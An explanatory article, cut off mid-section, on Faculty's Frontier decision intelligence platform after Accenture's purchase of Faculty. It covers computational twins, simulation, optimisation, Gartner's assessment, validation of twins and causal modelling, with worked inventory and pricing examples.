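# Faculty Frontier: the decision intelligence platform and its integration into Accenture

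## Faculty, Accenture and the idea of decision intelligence

Faculty Frontier is software that helps organisations choose between courses of action, such as how much stock to hold or how to plan a clinical trial. It connects an organisation's data, predictive models and business rules into a simulation of its operations, compares possible decisions in that simulation, and recommends one. Frontier is made by Faculty, a London artificial intelligence company which the consultancy Accenture has owned since March 2026. Most public information about Frontier comes from those two companies. The fullest outside assessment is by Gartner, an American research firm that rates business software.

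### The two companies

Marc Warner, Angie Ma and Andy Brookes founded Faculty in 2014 as the Advanced Skills Initiative, a fellowship that prepared people with science doctorates for jobs in data science. The company later traded as ASI Data Science, moved into consulting and software, and took its present name in February 2019. Faculty's *hello world* (2019) announced the change. By then the company had completed more than 300 commercial projects, by its own count, and had worked with easyJet, Tesco, the BBC and the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. During the 2016 referendum, it had also worked for Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. Some of its later government contracts drew complaints about conflicts of interest. Faculty answered that it followed procurement rules, and said it had given up political work in 2019.

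Accenture is a Dublin-based consultancy that advises companies and governments on technology and builds and runs much of it for them. Generative AI, which can write text and code, threatens some of this work but also creates demand for more. The Irish Times' *Will Dublin-headquartered Accenture survive or thrive in the age of AI?* (2026) reported that Accenture was betting that companies would need its help to roll out AI, and was preparing an investor day to reassure investors worried that they might not.

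Accenture agreed on 6 January 2026 to buy Faculty, which had about 400 staff, on undisclosed terms, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). Accenture completed the purchase on 16 March, when Warner became chief technology officer of the whole group (Accenture, 2026).

### One decision, five tools

Decision intelligence refers to software and methods that model a decision explicitly, predict the results of the options, and recommend or take one. An explicit model sets out, in a form a computer can use, what the organisation can choose, what it cannot control, what it wants, and what limits it must respect. In *Magic Quadrant for Decision Intelligence Platforms*, Gartner's report on the market, Pidsley and Idoine (2026) also include how an organisation evaluates the outcomes of its decisions and improves later ones.

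The difference from more familiar tools is easiest to see with an example. At the launch of Frontier, Faculty described a manufacturer that wants enough stock to serve its customers without tying up too much cash or getting stuck with old products when a new one is ready to ship (Digitalisation World, *Faculty launches “Frontier” to drive better organisational decision making*). Suppose, with invented figures, that the manufacturer must decide how many units to make in the last batch of an old model. Each unit costs £30 to make and sells for £100, but any left over when the new model arrives will sell for £20.

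A reporting dashboard displays what has already happened. It might show that the firm sold 1,000 units last quarter and ran out of stock twice. That is useful, but the manager still has to work out what follows from it.

Suppose a forecast gives a 30% chance that customers will want 800 units, a 40% chance of 1,000 and a 30% chance of 1,200. The right amount to stock depends on these probabilities and on the cost of having too much or too little, which a demand forecast doesn't include. A manager in a hurry may well make 1,000 units, the average, without considering that cost.

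A fixed rules engine applies instructions that people wrote in advance. If the rule is "make 10% more units than we sold last quarter" and sales were 1,000, it returns 1,100. It does this instantly and every time, and an auditor can check why. But it would still return 1,100 if leftover units were worthless or the forecast had just collapsed, until somebody rewrote the rule.

A chatbot built on a large language model can discuss the problem in plain English, and a good one will do the sum correctly if it is given the figures and a clear question. But nobody has settled beforehand which costs, limits and goals the answer must take into account, so two managers who describe the problem differently can get different batch sizes, and the firm has no standing model to test against results. Pidsley and Idoine predict that by 2027 a quarter of "ungoverned" decisions made with language models will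 cause financial or reputational loss, partly because the models tend to give answers that agree with their users' views. They don't show how they derived the figure, so it is best read as a statement of concern.

A decision intelligence system starts from the forecast and works out what each batch size would earn under each level of demand:

| Units made | Demand of 800 (30%) | Demand of 1,000 (40%) | Demand of 1,200 (30%) | Average profit |
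|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | £56,000 | £56,000 | £56,000 | £56,000 |
| 1,000 | £54,000 | £70,000 | £70,000 | £65,200 |
| 1,200 | £52,000 | £68,000 | £84,000 | £68,000 |

The best of the three is 1,200, a fifth more than the average forecast. A missed sale costs the firm £70 in lost profit while a leftover unit costs it only £10, so it is better to make slightly too many than slightly too few. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. In simple cases, the best batch is the smallest one whose probability of covering demand is at least the cost of a missed sale divided by the sum of the two costs, here 70 ÷ 80 = 0.875. A batch of 1,000 covers demand with probability 0.7, which is too low, so the answer is 1,200. If the cost of making a unit rises to £60, the ratio falls to 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5 and the best batch drops to 1,000, even though the forecast is unchanged.

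### Prediction, simulation and optimisation

The stock example combines three operations that recur throughout any account of Frontier.

Prediction means estimating something unknown from data. Here it supplied the probability of each level of demand. Machine learning systems make predictions by finding patterns in past records and extending them to new cases, which works as long as the new cases resemble the old ones. A prediction with probabilities attached is much more useful for making a decision than a single number. In this example, a prediction of 1,000 alone would have left out the 30% chance of 1,200, which determined the choice of batch.

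Simulation uses a model of a process to compute what would follow from a given choice. In the table, this takes only a few lines of arithmetic. No simple formula covers a whole real operation, because suppliers deliver late, orders arrive in clumps, and a batch of one product delays another. The usual approach is to build a step-by-step computer model of the process and run it thousands of times, drawing new random values for everything uncertain on each run. This produces a spread of outcomes for each option, including the rare bad ones.

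Optimisation searches the allowed options for the one that best meets a stated goal. A person can compare three batch sizes by eye, but handling thousands of products and dozens of warehouses takes an algorithm, called an optimiser. Its result depends on the limits and the goal, both of which people have to supply. If the warehouse holds only 1,100 units, for example, the best batch is 1,100, with an average profit of £66,600. If a firm cannot survive a bad quarter, its goal might be the highest worst-case profit instead of the highest average. The best choice in the same table is then 800 units, the smallest batch, because it never earns less than £56,000.

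Errors pass down this chain. If the forecast leaves out a real chance that demand will fall to 400, the simulated profits will be too high. If that chance is large enough, the optimiser will also choose too large a batch. Nothing in the output will show that anything is wrong. Searching for the best score can add to the error, because the highest-scoring of many options is often one whose score is too high.

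Commercial products cross these boundaries. Pidsley and Idoine require six features of a decision intelligence platform, including a visual tool for modelling decisions, a way to execute them, and records for monitoring and auditing them. They list optimisation and simulation only as "common" features, alongside machine learning, business rules and dashboards. A product can therefore belong to Gartner's category without simulating anything, and several vendors in the category expanded older rules engines into their platforms. Frontier, by contrast, is built around a simulation, which Faculty calls a computational twin.

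### Frontier from 2022 to 2025

Faculty launched Frontier on 18 May 2022. Warner wrote in Faculty's *A new frontier for decision-making* (2022) that the company had spent two years building it. He said the main lesson from hundreds of earlier AI projects was that the most important use of AI at the time was to help people make better decisions. He thought artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, was still some way off ("hopefully"), and that until then AI would do most good by helping people make sense of more data than they could otherwise handle. Frontier was to be a layer on top of a customer's existing software.

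In 2022 Faculty sold the product as software that could describe the current state of a business, predict how it would change and prescribe a response. In the stock example, these are a dashboard, a forecast and an optimiser in one package. The pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the energy crisis had disrupted supply chains, and Faculty aimed the launch at firms with that problem. It cited the National Health Service as an existing user. In the launch release reported by Digitalisation World, Faculty offered customers a view of how likely an outcome was, but also the ability "to know what will happen" before they acted, which a simulation cannot provide.

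Faculty (2025) announced Frontier 3 in mid-October of that year, and by then the problem the platform promised to solve had changed. Brookes, now the chief technology officer, said that very few organisations get beyond AI pilots and that customers did not want another experiment. The new version was meant to bring AI into everyday decisions across a company. It included an AI agent called ADA, which staff could question in ordinary language, and a first specialist agent for clinical trials. Faculty supported the launch with a Gartner prediction that AI agents would augment or automate half of all business decisions by 2027. That prediction is broad, since "augment" could cover a manager who glances at a suggestion and ignores it.

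### Gartner's assessment

Gartner published its first Magic Quadrant for decision intelligence platforms on 26 January 2026. Gartner defines these platforms broadly, as software for building "decision-centric solutions" that combine data, analytics, knowledge and AI to support, augment or automate decisions by people or machines. In its 2024 survey of data and analytics executives, a third said their organisations had already deployed decision intelligence in some form.

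A Magic Quadrant is a chart with two axes. The vertical axis, Ability to Execute, is Gartner's judgement of how well a vendor delivers today. Pidsley and Idoine gave high weight to the product, the vendor's finances, its record of responding to the market and its marketing, and medium weight to sales and customer experience. The horizontal axis, Completeness of Vision, covers where the vendor is heading, with most weight on its understanding of the market, its product strategy and its innovation. Vendors that score well on both axes are Leaders. Those stronger on vision are Visionaries, those stronger on execution are Challengers, and the rest are Niche Players.

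Of the 17 vendors, Gartner named six as Leaders: FICO, SAS, Aera Technology, IBM, ACTICO and Quantexa. Faculty and the insurance software company Sapiens were the only two Visionaries. Palantir, the American data company to which Bloomberg compared Faculty, does not appear on the chart. Gartner gave it an honourable mention for the custom-built solutions its Foundry product offers, but found that it did not meet the market definition.

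Pidsley and Idoine credit Faculty with flexible pricing, a good understanding of the market and a clear focus on particular industries, above all life sciences. They identify computational twins as Frontier's distinguishing feature. However, they caution that Frontier has "limited depth and quality" in the capabilities they consider critical, and that it lacks real-time data streaming, the preparation of mixed kinds of data, and conventional knowledge graphs (databases of how things relate to one another). They call the previous year's releases of mandatory features "underwhelming". Faculty also had little presence outside Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the one weakness that a global owner might fix fairly quickly.

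Few of Faculty's own customers had adopted Frontier, which is a more important caution than the missing features. The low adoption fits a company that earned its reputation on custom projects and began selling a product later. According to the report, Faculty planned for 2026 to make Frontier easier to deploy without "forward-deployed" engineers, the vendor's own staff working alongside the customer, which fits the same history. It also planned a tool to track the business impact of each decision automatically. Both plans suggest that in early 2026 deploying Frontier still took a good deal of skilled help, and that measuring its business impact was largely manual.

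Faculty (2026) publicised the result three days later, presenting it as recognition of its pedigree and leaving out the cautions. Vendors commonly use the chart this way. For example, o9 Solutions, a supply chain software company, advertises its place among the Niche Players.

Gartner required products to be on general sale by 1 September 2025, six weeks before Frontier 3 appeared, so its criticisms probably apply to the previous version. A vendor's position also depends on much besides the software. The marketing score, for instance, includes search-engine results and how often Gartner's own clients ask about the vendor, and it counts for more than the entire customer experience score. Gartner considered whether customers got the benefits they expected as one part of the customer experience score. However, its published criteria do not include a test of whether the decisions a platform recommends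 turn out better than the ones people would have made without it, which is what a buyer of a product like Frontier would most want to know.

Frontier has too few user reviews to fill the gap. It had a rating of 4.2 out of 5 from five reviews on Gartner Peer Insights, the firm's site for customer ratings, as of 23 July 2026. PeerSpot, a rival site, had no reviews of it. If Gartner's site counts reviews equally, a sixth customer awarding one star would lower the rating to about 3.7. The site checks reviews for quality and relevance before publishing them, but this cannot make five volunteers representative of a customer base. Frontier is not unusual in having so few reviews. A spreadsheet add-in in the same Gartner category has a score of 5.0 from one review.

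## How Frontier simulates a business

Frontier's computational twin represents a business process and the decisions people make within it. Faculty was already using the term when it launched the product. In *Computational twins; the key to merging operational and strategic planning*, Feige (2022) explained that a decision that looks best to one department can be worse for the whole business. For example, a warehouse that saves money by sending out only full lorries may cause the sales team to miss its delivery dates. Feige, then Faculty's director of AI, wanted a model broad enough to include both effects.

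Faculty's product page *Modelling Business Reality* outlines how the twin works. Most of the public detail comes from Digital Marketplace's *Faculty Frontier*, the company's entry in the British government's catalogue of cloud software.

### From recorded events to simulated ones

When a firm receives orders, inspects the goods, packs them and sends them out, its computers record most of this as it happens. For example, they might record that order 4127 arrived at 9:02 on Monday and that an inspector passed it at 14:30 on Tuesday. Each entry is an event, and a file of these entries is an event log. Every firm keeps its records differently, so Faculty's engineers build custom software to import each customer's data.

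In Frontier, each order is an element, and inspection, packing and dispatch are the stages it moves through. Each element has its own details, such as the product and the promised delivery date. In a hospital, the elements might be patients and the stages might be triage, treatment and discharge. Playing the recorded events through the model in sequence reconstructs the state of the business at a past moment, for example with 40 orders waiting for inspection and 25 in packing. Faculty's *Real-World Decision Testing* calls this historical playback.

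The simulation uses predictive models to generate future events. One model might estimate how long an order will wait for inspection, and another its probability of passing. The computer draws a random outcome from these estimates, treats it as an event, updates the state and moves on to the next event. An order that passes joins the packing queue. If both packers are busy, it has to wait, even though no model predicted a delay for that order. Separate predictions for each order would miss such delays, because they arise when orders compete for the same staff.

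Each run gives one possible future. Frontier can carry out many runs in parallel on a customer's cloud servers, and it saves the metrics over time and snapshots of the state. A user can then change an input, such as the number of packers, and run the simulation again. Frontier's interface for business users separates the inputs an organisation controls, like staffing, from its assumptions about things it does not control, like the number of orders that will arrive. According to the Digital Marketplace entry, the programming interface does not separate them, so a programmer who connects the twin directly to other software has to keep track of which inputs the organisation controls.

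Oliver (2026), in *The problem isn't AI. It’s that decisions are invisible*, describes the simulation as part of a longer chain. Analysis leads to a decision, the decision to an action, and the action to events, which change the state of the business and eventually its metrics. Oliver, Frontier's head of product, argues that most business software covers the analysis and the metrics, and that firms rarely record the decision in between. The twin is meant to compute the events, the changes in state and the metrics before anyone takes the action.

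### One state for every department

In many firms the sales team forecasts revenue, the warehouse team forecasts shipments and the finance team forecasts cash, each in its own spreadsheet. The sales team may expect 200 orders to go out next week while the warehouse team expects 20 of them to fail inspection.

A computational twin gets all these totals by counting the same simulated orders. If 174 orders pass inspection in one run, the same 174 reach the packers and produce that run's revenue. When an analyst lowers the pass rate, all the departments' forecasts change together. Faculty calls this "cross-system coherence", and it is probably the design's most useful property for a large organisation whose departments plan separately.

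However, forecasts that agree can all be wrong. If the twin's pass rate is too high, sales, warehouse and finance will all plan for goods that never ship. With separate spreadsheets, the warehouse's lower number might have led the teams to discuss the difference.

### Computational twins and digital twins

Faculty says a computational twin is fundamentally different from a digital twin, which is a virtual copy of a particular object or system. According to Faculty's *What is a computational twin?* (2023), a computational twin is broader because it covers a whole process, from customer demand through manufacturing to the delivery of each product. Faculty's *AI simulation* (2024) gives a virtual Formula 1 car as an example of a digital twin. A computational twin is meant to extend that idea from one car to a worldwide organisation.

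Outside Faculty, the term "digital twin" already covers both. *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), from the US National Academies, defines one as a virtual representation of a "natural, engineered, or social system". The representation must be kept up to date with data from the real system and be able to make predictions and inform decisions. Its results must also lead to changes in the real system. The report's examples include aircraft and nuclear reactors, but also hospital operations, the kind of process for which Faculty reserves the term "computational twin".

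Other researchers also apply the term to processes. *The philosophical foundations of digital twinning* (Wagg, Burr and colleagues, 2025) allows twins of either objects or processes. According to *FacProcessTwin* (2026), most twins on factory floors represent a single machine or sensor, but the paper uses "process twin" for a model of a whole production process. In *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026), a "digital process twin" is a model built from event logs with statistics and machine learning, and used to estimate the effects of changing the process. This is very close to Faculty's description of its product. Faculty isn't strict about the distinction either. Its 2023 article gives overseeing a manufacturing process as a use of digital twins, and the company has an entry for Frontier with the Digital Twin Hub, which keeps a register of digital twin suppliers.

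Whether a Frontier installation is a digital twin depends largely on how the customer uses it. Under a common test described by Wagg and colleagues, a digital model has no connection to the real system, a digital shadow receives data from it, and a digital twin also sends back controls or interventions. The National Academies allow this exchange to be slow and to involve a person, such as updating the twin of an aircraft engine after each flight. A Frontier installation that takes in new data every week and guides the next week's staffing would therefore be a digital twin, while one that a firm uses once to compare three plans would be a digital model. Faculty promised updates from real-time data in 2023, but Gartner found in 2026 that Frontier lacked real-time data streaming. Weekly updates are enough for a lot of planning, but not for directing a packing line minute by minute.

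### What is new besides the name

Frontier's engine is a discrete-event simulator, according to unsigned notes from November 2024 on a Faculty white paper, *The Computational Twin Engine*. Discrete-event simulation is a decades-old method that represents a process as items that arrive, queue for limited staff or equipment, and move on. The computer jumps from each event to the next without simulating the time between them. Faculty's entry in the government catalogue lists arrivals, queues, resources and transitions among Frontier's features.

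In a traditional simulation, an analyst writes the rules by hand, such as "inspection takes 10 to 15 minutes" or "nine in ten orders pass". Faculty argued in 2023 that earlier digital models of organisations worked badly because businesses are too complicated to describe in a few rules, and that machine learning can now find the rules in data. A predictive model inside the twin could estimate each order's chance of passing from its supplier and product.

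This improves on using one average for every order, but Faculty was not alone in making the improvement. An article published by INFORMS (2023), the American association for operations research, presented machine learning and process mining as the natural next step for the simulation package Simul8. Process mining analyzes event logs to find out how a process actually runs. *Rethinking Business Process Simulation* (Özdemir, Kirchdorfer and colleagues, 2025) cites several research programs that build a simulation automatically from an event log.

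Faculty's own contribution seems to be mainly engineering and packaging. Frontier provides a reusable engine that can hold a customer's existing models, and tools for comparing scenarios and recording decisions. Hardwick, who helped design the engine, says in a CV that rewriting it in the programming language Rust made it five times faster. An organisation that would otherwise have to assemble all this itself might find Frontier well worth buying, but the packaging is not evidence that Frontier predicts more accurately than its rivals.

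Faculty makes a different argument for the design when data are scarce. In *Agents are automating the ‘white box’ world of decision-making*, Hardwick (2026) contrasts simulations with "black box" models, which may predict well but give no reasons people can examine. In a simulation, a manager can trace a fall in dispatches to a queue at packing. Experts can also add facts missing from the data, such as the rule that no order leaves before inspection. Black-box models can still run inside the simulation where they predict better. Hardwick recommends simulation for rare, new and high-stakes decisions, where past data are sparse or irrelevant.

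A firm with too little historical data to train a model also has too little to test a simulation. A simulation always produces an explanation, which a manager may find convincing even if the simulation is wrong. Hardwick adds that AI coding agents can now take minutes to write a simulation that used to require a serious software project. If that is right, the slow and expensive part of building a twin will be checking its accuracy.

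### How a shared cause makes a twin overconfident

An easy mistake in such a model is to treat the elements as independent when something affects many of them at once. Suppose the firm inspects 200 orders a week and each has a 0.9 chance of passing. The expected number of passes is 200 × 0.9 = 180. If the orders are independent, the variance is 200 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18, and the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is √18, or about 4. A manager could then safely plan for between 170 and 190 passes.

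Now suppose that in one week out of ten a supplier sends a bad batch of material, which cuts every order's chance of passing to 0.6. The expected number falls only slightly, to 0.9 × 180 + 0.1 × 120 = 174. The standard deviation rises much more, because the variance now has two parts. Random variation in individual orders contributes 21 on average, and the difference between good and bad weeks contributes 0.9 × 0.1 × 60² = 324. The total variance is 345, so the standard deviation is about 19.

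Imagine a twin that has learned the correct average pass rate, 87%, but simulates each order independently. It gives the right expected number and far too narrow a range:

| Model | Expected passes | Standard deviation | Chance of 140 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent orders, each with a 0.87 chance | 174 | 4.8 | Less than one in a billion |
| One week in ten has a bad batch | 174 | 18.6 | About 10% |

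A manager who relied on the first row would not plan for a week with 120 good orders, although such weeks come about five times a year. More orders make the problem worse. With 20,000 orders a week and the same risk to all of them, the independent model gives a standard deviation of about 48, because individual luck mostly cancels out, while the true figure is about 1,800.

The remedy is to draw the shared cause once in each run. The simulation first selects at random whether the week has a bad batch, then simulates every order with a 0.9 or 0.6 chance accordingly. Faculty advertises that its twins can represent causal relationships, so a modeller could presumably do this in Frontier. But someone has to know about bad batches or have data from a week with one. Strikes, storms and computer failures also affect many elements at once, and a twin built from two calm years of records may contain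 none of them.

### Checking a twin against the past

The National Academies distinguish verification, which determines whether a program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which determines how well the model represents the real world for its intended use. The independent twin above could pass verification because its arithmetic is correct.

Analysts usually validate a simulation by testing it on past periods. For example, they might build it from records up to the end of June, simulate July to September, and compare the result with what happened. The model must not use anything learned after June, including a correction an engineer made in August. Frontier's historical playback could provide the starting state for such a test. Playback alone is a much weaker test, because a model that replays recorded events will reproduce the past whether or not it can predict anything.

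A good test also checks calibration, which means that events given a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time and results fall inside a 95% range about 95% of the time. Faculty advertises confidence intervals for Frontier's scenarios, and customers should check them for the totals they plan with. The twin that gives every order a 0.87 chance of passing is calibrated for individual orders, since 87% of orders pass over many weeks. But its 95% range for the weekly total is 165 to 183, and the real total falls within that range in only about 71% of weeks. A short test could miss this error, because a three-month period has about a one in four chance of containing no bad batch.

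Finally, the analyst needs a simple baseline to compare the twin against, such as predicting that next week will be the same as last week. A twin that takes months to build should forecast more accurately than this baseline. If it doesn't, it may still help people understand the process, but the firm has no reason to trust its forecasts over the baseline's.

Recent research suggests that even specialists find these tests hard to get right. Özdemir and colleagues simulated a loan application process with a program that reproduced it well, then added a surge in applications near the start of the test period. The error in the simulated timing of arrivals rose from 0.00 to 121.87 on a standard measure, although the simulation still modelled the process well as it was before the surge. They conclude that the usual test does not distinguish a bad model from a change in conditions. They also found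 large changes in how long cases took in half of the processes researchers commonly use for such tests.

The second criticism is that the usual measure sorts the hourly counts before comparing them, so it ignores when things happened. If a call centre receives 5, 4, 3, 1 and 1 calls in successive hours, a simulation that gives 1, 3, 1, 5 and 4 gets a perfect score. One that gives 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1 is nearly right but scores worse. In a test on real data, a model in which every case arrived at exactly the average interval scored better than one with realistic variation (42.7 against 55.8, where lower is better). A firm that used this score to choose between two twins could pick the one that understates uncertainty more.

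Özdemir and colleagues propose training prediction models on the simulated records and comparing their performance with that of models trained on real records. This measures how faithfully a simulation reproduces the process in the data. A firm deciding about next quarter also needs to know how well the twin works when conditions change, so it should keep the test on later periods.

Simulation software may be unable to model some parts of a process. *Data-Driven Heuristic-Guided Business Process Redesign* (2026) describes simulations built from two event logs in which most gaps between activities were short but a few lasted for days. The software's delay model could not fit that pattern, so the simulations left those delays out, even though a customer whose order sat untouched for four days would care most about that wait. The paper also excludes quality and flexibility on the grounds that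 simulation could not capture them.

### The claim of 98% accuracy

In its 2023 article, Faculty offered businesses "true scenario planning with predictive accuracy of around 98%". It did not specify the quantity predicted, the time horizon, or a baseline for comparison, and it did not name a customer or describe a test.

A figure like this can be true and still be weak evidence that a computational twin is useful. In the inspection example, someone without a twin who predicted 180 passes every week would be wrong by an average of three or four orders in normal weeks, an accuracy of about 98%. In the weeks with a bad batch, when a good forecast would be most valuable, the same prediction would be too high by about half.

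The level of detail also matters. If a firm sells 100 products in equal amounts and its forecast for each is typically wrong by 20%, independent errors will mostly cancel, and its forecast of total sales will be wrong by only about 2%. The total is then 98% accurate, but a warehouse manager deciding how much of each product to stock still has to work with the 20% errors. The time horizon matters too, since 98% accuracy might be unremarkable for tomorrow's orders but would be extraordinary for orders a year ahead.

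The claim is therefore best treated as marketing until Faculty says what it measured. The company's product pages and articles on the computational twin, and its entry in the government catalogue, don't compare a twin's predictions with later results. They also don't explain how the twin represents shared causes or how Faculty decides that a twin is accurate enough to use. According to the Digital Marketplace entry, Faculty and the buyer's technical staff typically validate the models together during deployment, so individual customers may well have seen such comparisons.

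In June, Faculty (2026) announced a set of development tools for clinical trial teams, which should make the work easier. The tools help engineers test a twin, compare it with real-world data and find the source of discrepancies, and AI agents suggest fixes. The announcement included no accuracy figures.

By contrast, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin of en route UK airspace* (2026) first defines the twin's purpose, which is to train and test AI agents that direct simulated air traffic. It then divides the claim that the twin is accurate into four parts: whether the data match the real world, whether the replayed flights match the data, whether the predicted flight paths match the replay, and how well the agents perform. An outsider can examine each part and see which comparison is supposed to support it. This openness is unusual in the field.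 Willcox and Segundo, in *The role of computational science in digital twins*, judged that publicity for digital twins outweighed the evidence of their success.

### Keeping a twin accurate once people act on it

A validated twin can go out of date when the process it simulates changes. Traditional methods for building simulations from event logs give old and new records equal weight. *Online Discovery of Simulation Models for Evolving Business Processes (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a method that instead updates the simulation as each new case comes in. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) proposes continually comparing simulated data with data from normal operation, without special experiments. Faculty tells buyers that Frontier's models may need further refinement as conditions change, but it has not published a schedule or threshold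 for this.

Acting on a forecast also makes it harder to check. If the twin predicts a long packing queue and the manager brings in a third packer, the queue never forms, and the forecast looks wrong although it was useful. A forecast can also be self-fulfilling, as when a firm that expects weak sales orders little stock, runs out, and records weak sales. Cambridge Judge Business School describes research on self-fulfilling predictions.

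Predictions about changes the firm has never made are the hardest to check. If a firm has always had two packers, its past data can show whether the twin predicts the packing queue well with two, but not with three. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) therefore counts a twin as accurate only if it correctly predicts how the real process responds to interventions. Laudy (2026) proposes separating the what-if results that data can test from those that still depend on assumptions, and stating how much uncertainty remains.

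Faculty gave its 98% figure for scenario planning, which predicts what would happen if a business made a change. A firm could test such a prediction by recording the twin's forecast of how a third packer would affect queues, adding a third packer at a randomly chosen half of its warehouses, and checking whether the difference in queues between the two halves matches the forecast.

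## How Frontier recommends a decision

To turn a computational twin's simulations into a recommendation, an organisation has to supply a goal, the actions it could take, and the constraints on them. An optimiser then tries actions in the simulation and returns the one that scores best.

*From recommendation to realisation* (Sportelli, 2026) gives Faculty's example of a manufacturer deciding how to divide next year's production between its factories. The goal is to lower overall cost, and the main constraint is meeting customer demand. The actions are the volumes each factory could make. Producing more at a cheap factory might raise transport costs or overload the site, so the optimiser has to score each plan across the whole network.

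With five factories, 20 products and ten possible volumes for each product at each factory, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible plans, too many to simulate one by one. If simple equations can describe the costs and limits, mathematical programming can find the best plan and prove that no other is better. If only a simulation can describe them, the usual approach is to score some plans, alter the promising ones and score those, without any guarantee of finding the best. On its *Frontier* product page, Faculty offers to "optimise for the configuration of choices" that leads to the best business outcomes. On another page, it says the twin can include "prescriptive models" that choose actions to serve a business goal. Faculty doesn't name a search method on either page.

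Random variation between simulation runs is another difficulty. Suppose the manufacturer compares 100 equally good plans, and its estimate of each plan's savings has a typical error of £10,000. The highest-scoring plan will look about £25,000 better than it is, by chance. Analysts can reduce this problem by testing every plan on the same simulated weeks. They can also correct the winner's score by simulating that plan again with fresh random numbers, but neither step corrects an error in the model itself.

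### How the optimiser inherits the model's error

Suppose a shop loses £4 for every unit it is short and £1 for every unit left over. Under the newsvendor rule, the best stock level covers demand 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%, of the time. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calls this proportion the critical fractile.

If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100, it stays below the mean plus 0.84 standard deviations 80% of the time, so the best stock level is about 1,084. An optimiser attached to a simulation would reach almost the same number by drawing thousands of random demands, adding up the cost of each stock level and choosing the cheapest.

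Now suppose a competitor has closed, raising true mean demand to 1,100, but the data don't yet show it. The optimiser still recommends 1,084.

| True mean demand | Stock | Chance of covering demand | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | £199 |
| 1,000 | 1,084 | 80% | £140 |
| 1,100 | 1,084 | 44% | £226 |
| 1,100 | 1,184 | 80% | £140 |

The shop now runs short in 56% of periods instead of the planned 20%, and pays £226 on average instead of the expected £140. The optimiser correctly found the best answer for a mean of 1,000, but a 10% error in the forecast was enough to make that a poor answer in practice.

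Accounting for error in the forecast would improve the recommendation in a way that a better optimiser could not. If the shop knows that its estimates of mean demand are typically wrong by 100 units, the simulation can draw a different mean on each run. The standard deviation of demand then rises to √(100² + 100²), or about 141, and the recommended stock rises to 1,119. That covers demand 58% of the time if the true mean is 1,100, which is still too low but an improvement. Faculty says the assumptions in Frontier's simulations can be adjusted, so a planner could also enter a mean of 1,100 and see how much the recommendation changes. If it changes a lot, the forecast deserves more attention before anyone orders stock.

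### Why a recommendation needs a causal model

The shop's order does not affect demand in this example, but many business decisions change the quantity a model predicts. In those cases, even an accurate forecast can lead to a bad recommendation.

Discounts are a good example, because managers tend to discount goods that already sell badly. Imagine a shop with two lamps:

| | Weekly sales at full price | Weekly sales with a discount | Share of weeks with a discount |
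|---|---|---|---|
| Popular lamp | 100 | 120 | 10% |
| Unpopular lamp | 20 | 30 | 90% |

A discount raises the sales of both lamps. But most of the discounted weeks in the records belong to the unpopular lamp, so average sales per lamp are 39 in discounted weeks and 92 in the others. A model that learned only this pattern would associate discounts with low sales. Its forecasts could be right on average for as long as the managers kept choosing discounts the same way. But the model would forecast sales of 184 lamps a week without discounts, so an optimiser using it to raise sales would end them. Actual sales would fall from 131 to 120.

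Popularity is a confounder here because it affects both the managers' choice and the result. A recommendation needs a causal model, which predicts what would happen to sales if the shop changed only the discount. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A New Machine Learning Approach Answers What-If Questions* explains that correlations may be enough to estimate whether a customer will repay a loan but are an unreliable guide to the effects of different choices.

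The most direct way to estimate such an effect is to run an experiment. The shop could choose at random which lamps to discount each week, so that popularity no longer influenced the choice. But pricing experiments can be expensive and can raise legal or ethical concerns about charging customers different prices, and their results go out of date as seasons and markets change.

A firm that has only its past records can compare each product with itself over time. Zhang, Nurbavliyev and colleagues did this in *A Debiased Machine Learning Framework for Optimizing Price Promotion within E-commerce*, using two months of data on more than half a million products from an online furniture retailer. They subtracted each product's average sales and discount from its daily figures. The model then learned how sales changed when a product's discount was higher than usual for that product. In the lamp example,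 this would reveal the gains of 20 and 10. An optimiser then chose one of six discounts for each product, from 0% to 25%, to maximise revenue within a discount budget.

They then ran a two-week randomised test on millions of products. Revenue was 3% higher and profit 2% higher than with the retailer's existing algorithm, which lacked the correction. The test is much stronger evidence than an accurate forecast because it measured the results of the decisions.

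Comparing a product with itself removes only the confounders that stay constant. If managers discount a lamp in the week a rival launches a better one, the discount will still look less effective than it is. The optimiser assumed that discounting one product does not take sales from another, which is doubtful for two similar sofas.

Other methods depend on different assumptions. *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail* (Gupta and Surendran, 2025) uses double machine learning to adjust for several confounders at once. One model predicts sales from the confounders and another predicts the discount. The analyst then checks whether sales are higher than predicted when the discount is higher than predicted. This works only if the firm has recorded the important confounders. A firm that automatically discounts anything unsold after 90 days could instead compare goods just before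 and just after that limit, assuming nothing else changes on day 90.

In 2023 Faculty said that Frontier "builds a causal model of your organisation". *Decision-making powered by AI* (2024) describes the software as connecting data and models to identify dependencies and causes. On its product page for the computational twin, Faculty says that the twin "codifies complex causal systems" and quantifies how actions relate to outcomes. Identifying causes suggests that the software finds them in data, while codifying them suggests that people supply them. The second is more plausible as a general method, because sales records alone cannot show whether discounts reduce sales or low sales prompt discounts. Faculty does not explain on any of the three pages how it estimates the size of an effect, or what experiments or assumptions support its estimates.

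How much this matters depends on the decision. Part of a twin's causal structure comes from the process it simulates. If orders queue for two packers, adding a third will shorten the queue for reasons anyone can check, and the simulation can estimate by how much. But the layout of a warehouse doesn't show how customers will respond to a discount. A buyer should therefore ask for experimental evidence mainly where a recommendation depends on how people will react, as with prices, advertising or staff incentives.

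### The path of one decision through Frontier 3

In Frontier 3, which Faculty released in October 2025, business users work in an interface called the Decision Hub. It contains workspaces called Decision Spaces, each supporting one particular decision. A Decision Space combines charts, scenarios and an optimiser, according to Faculty's *End-to-end Decision Management*.

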